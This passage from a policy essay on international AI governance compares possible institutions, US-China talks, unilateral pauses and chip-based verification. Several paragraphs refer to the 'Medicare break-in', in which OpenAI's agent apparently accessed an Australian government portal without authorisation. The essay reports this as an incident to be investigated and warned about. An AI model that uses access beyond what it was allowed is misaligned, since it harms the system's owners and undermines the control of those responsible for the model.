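| **Scientific assessment** | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Whether claims about AI's abilities and dangers are true | Test results and incident reports |
| **Inspection** | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Whether anyone is training or using models in forbidden ways | Records of chips and entry to data centres |
| **Shared standards** | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether each government enforces the standards on its own companies | Access to national regulators and their files |
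| **Joint research** | CERN | Whether partners contribute what they promised and keep models secure | Money, computing power and researchers |

Ho and co-authors would put standards and inspection in one organisation. They also suggest a body to widen access to AI in poorer countries, as Gavi does for vaccines.

An assessment panel is the easiest of these to create because it can't order anyone to do anything. The IPCC takes several years to complete a full assessment, and governments approve its summary line by line. An AI panel that worked at that speed would describe models no longer in use. It would also need developers' permission to see much of the evidence about frontier models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

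Nuclear inspectors compare the nuclear material a country declares with what they can measure. About eight kilograms of missing plutonium concerns them, because that could be enough for a bomb. AI has no equivalent material. Chips come closest, since large training runs need many thousands of them, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

Civil aviation relies on governments to supervise their own airlines. ICAO audits the governments, and the United States bars airlines from starting new services to its airports if their home regulator falls short. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes the same for AI. An international organisation would certify countries, and members would refuse AI products from those that failed. This would give importing countries a part in enforcement. Aviation rules also put the country where an aircraft crashes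 in charge of the investigation, and the country that built it may send representatives. Under such a rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare break-in and OpenAI would have had to hand over its records.

A joint laboratory would need to inspect the least because it would do its own work. Ho and co-authors warn that a safety research laboratory might draw experts away from the developers, where they could affect real models, and that developers might not trust the laboratory with those models.

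### The United Nations so far

The UN has begun with assessment and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is to publish an annual report, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither may deal with military uses or bind any government. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. President Trump has since declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

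Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare break-in to reporters in New York. The Council is one of the few international bodies that can bind every country. In 2004 it required all of them to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could limit frontier AI only if the two countries with the most to lose from such limits agreed. Australia is not a permanent member, so it cannot veto decisions that would bind it.

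### The United States and China

Two days after that briefing, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of incidents. Another exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported beforehand that the governments had chosen 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as due that month, and suggested that they next cover what developers must do before releasing a model. There seems to be no public confirmation that the exchange took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result by early December.

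The plans were modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

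In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website could trigger a warning between the two governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese statistics portal instead of an Australian one, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents.

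Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying once that this covered "any military decisions" and once that it covered any "major military operation". A drone choosing a single target might fall under the first description but not the second. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi himself said AI should always remain under human control, which is broader and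 harder to test.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

Many opponents of limits argue that if one country slows down, developers elsewhere will continue, so the danger will arrive anyway and the country that slowed down will have lost its influence over it. This is true for Australia but hardly matters there, because Australia has no frontier developer to slow down.

The argument is only partly right for the country in the lead. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, who don't slow down when the Americans pause. If the Americans pause for six months, the first dangerous model arrives six months later than it would have, and the United States still leads. If they pause for twelve, it arrives eight months later, because a Chinese developer builds it first. The delay equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. Chinese developers might catch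 up later if they depend on copying American models, or sooner if the pause encouraged them to invest more.

A leading country can slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts, but it needs an agreement to slow down for longer. Nobody knows how long that lead is. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips, though he was defending American policy when he said so. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

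Chip controls could lengthen the United States' lead and leave more time for caution. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The November rule is meant to block much of this renting. But China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals take more risks when enmity between them grows. The controls would therefore reduce the danger only if the United States used the extra time for safety instead of extending its lead.

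### Objections to an international agreement

Large training runs are harder to hide than code, so inspectors might be able to verify an agreement to limit AI, even though critics say code is too easy to hide for anyone to do so. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 50,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checked reliable records from 60 chips chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which would provide such records. Manufacturers would have to make the snapshots hard to fake.

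Random checks would miss chips that a country never declared. The same think tank had forecast that smuggling would supply another 7 percent of China's advanced computing power, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory. This is easier because few companies make the most advanced ones. The promise to keep people involved in military decisions is much harder to verify, since an army could show inspectors a weapon that waits for human approval, then remove that step in wartime with a software update. Governments should expect more from a limit on large training runs than from that promise.

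Poorer countries have reason to worry that an agreement to limit AI would make the current leaders' advantage permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Those states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but they still have their weapons. A global cap on AI at today's level would leave American and Chinese companies ahead of everyone else. Without a cap, they might pull further ahead, and other countries would also bear the risks of more advanced AI. Countries without a developer could refuse to sign unless the leaders gave them access to the capped models and seats on the body that sets the cap. A promise to share later would be less reliable, as the disarmament promise showed.

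The last worry is that authoritarian governments would get a veto over democracies. They would in any body that decides by consensus, and China already has a veto in the Security Council. But the IAEA's board can decide by majority vote, and a group of willing countries could start certifying regulators without inviting everyone. A limit on the most powerful models would be of little use unless China joined, so China could demand concessions for its consent. But China's bargaining power comes from its chips and engineers, and it would have that power even without an institution. China's refusal also would not stop other countries from regulating their own developers. Australia and the United States, for example, could agree without China's consent that each will report AI break-ins on the other's systems within 72 hours.
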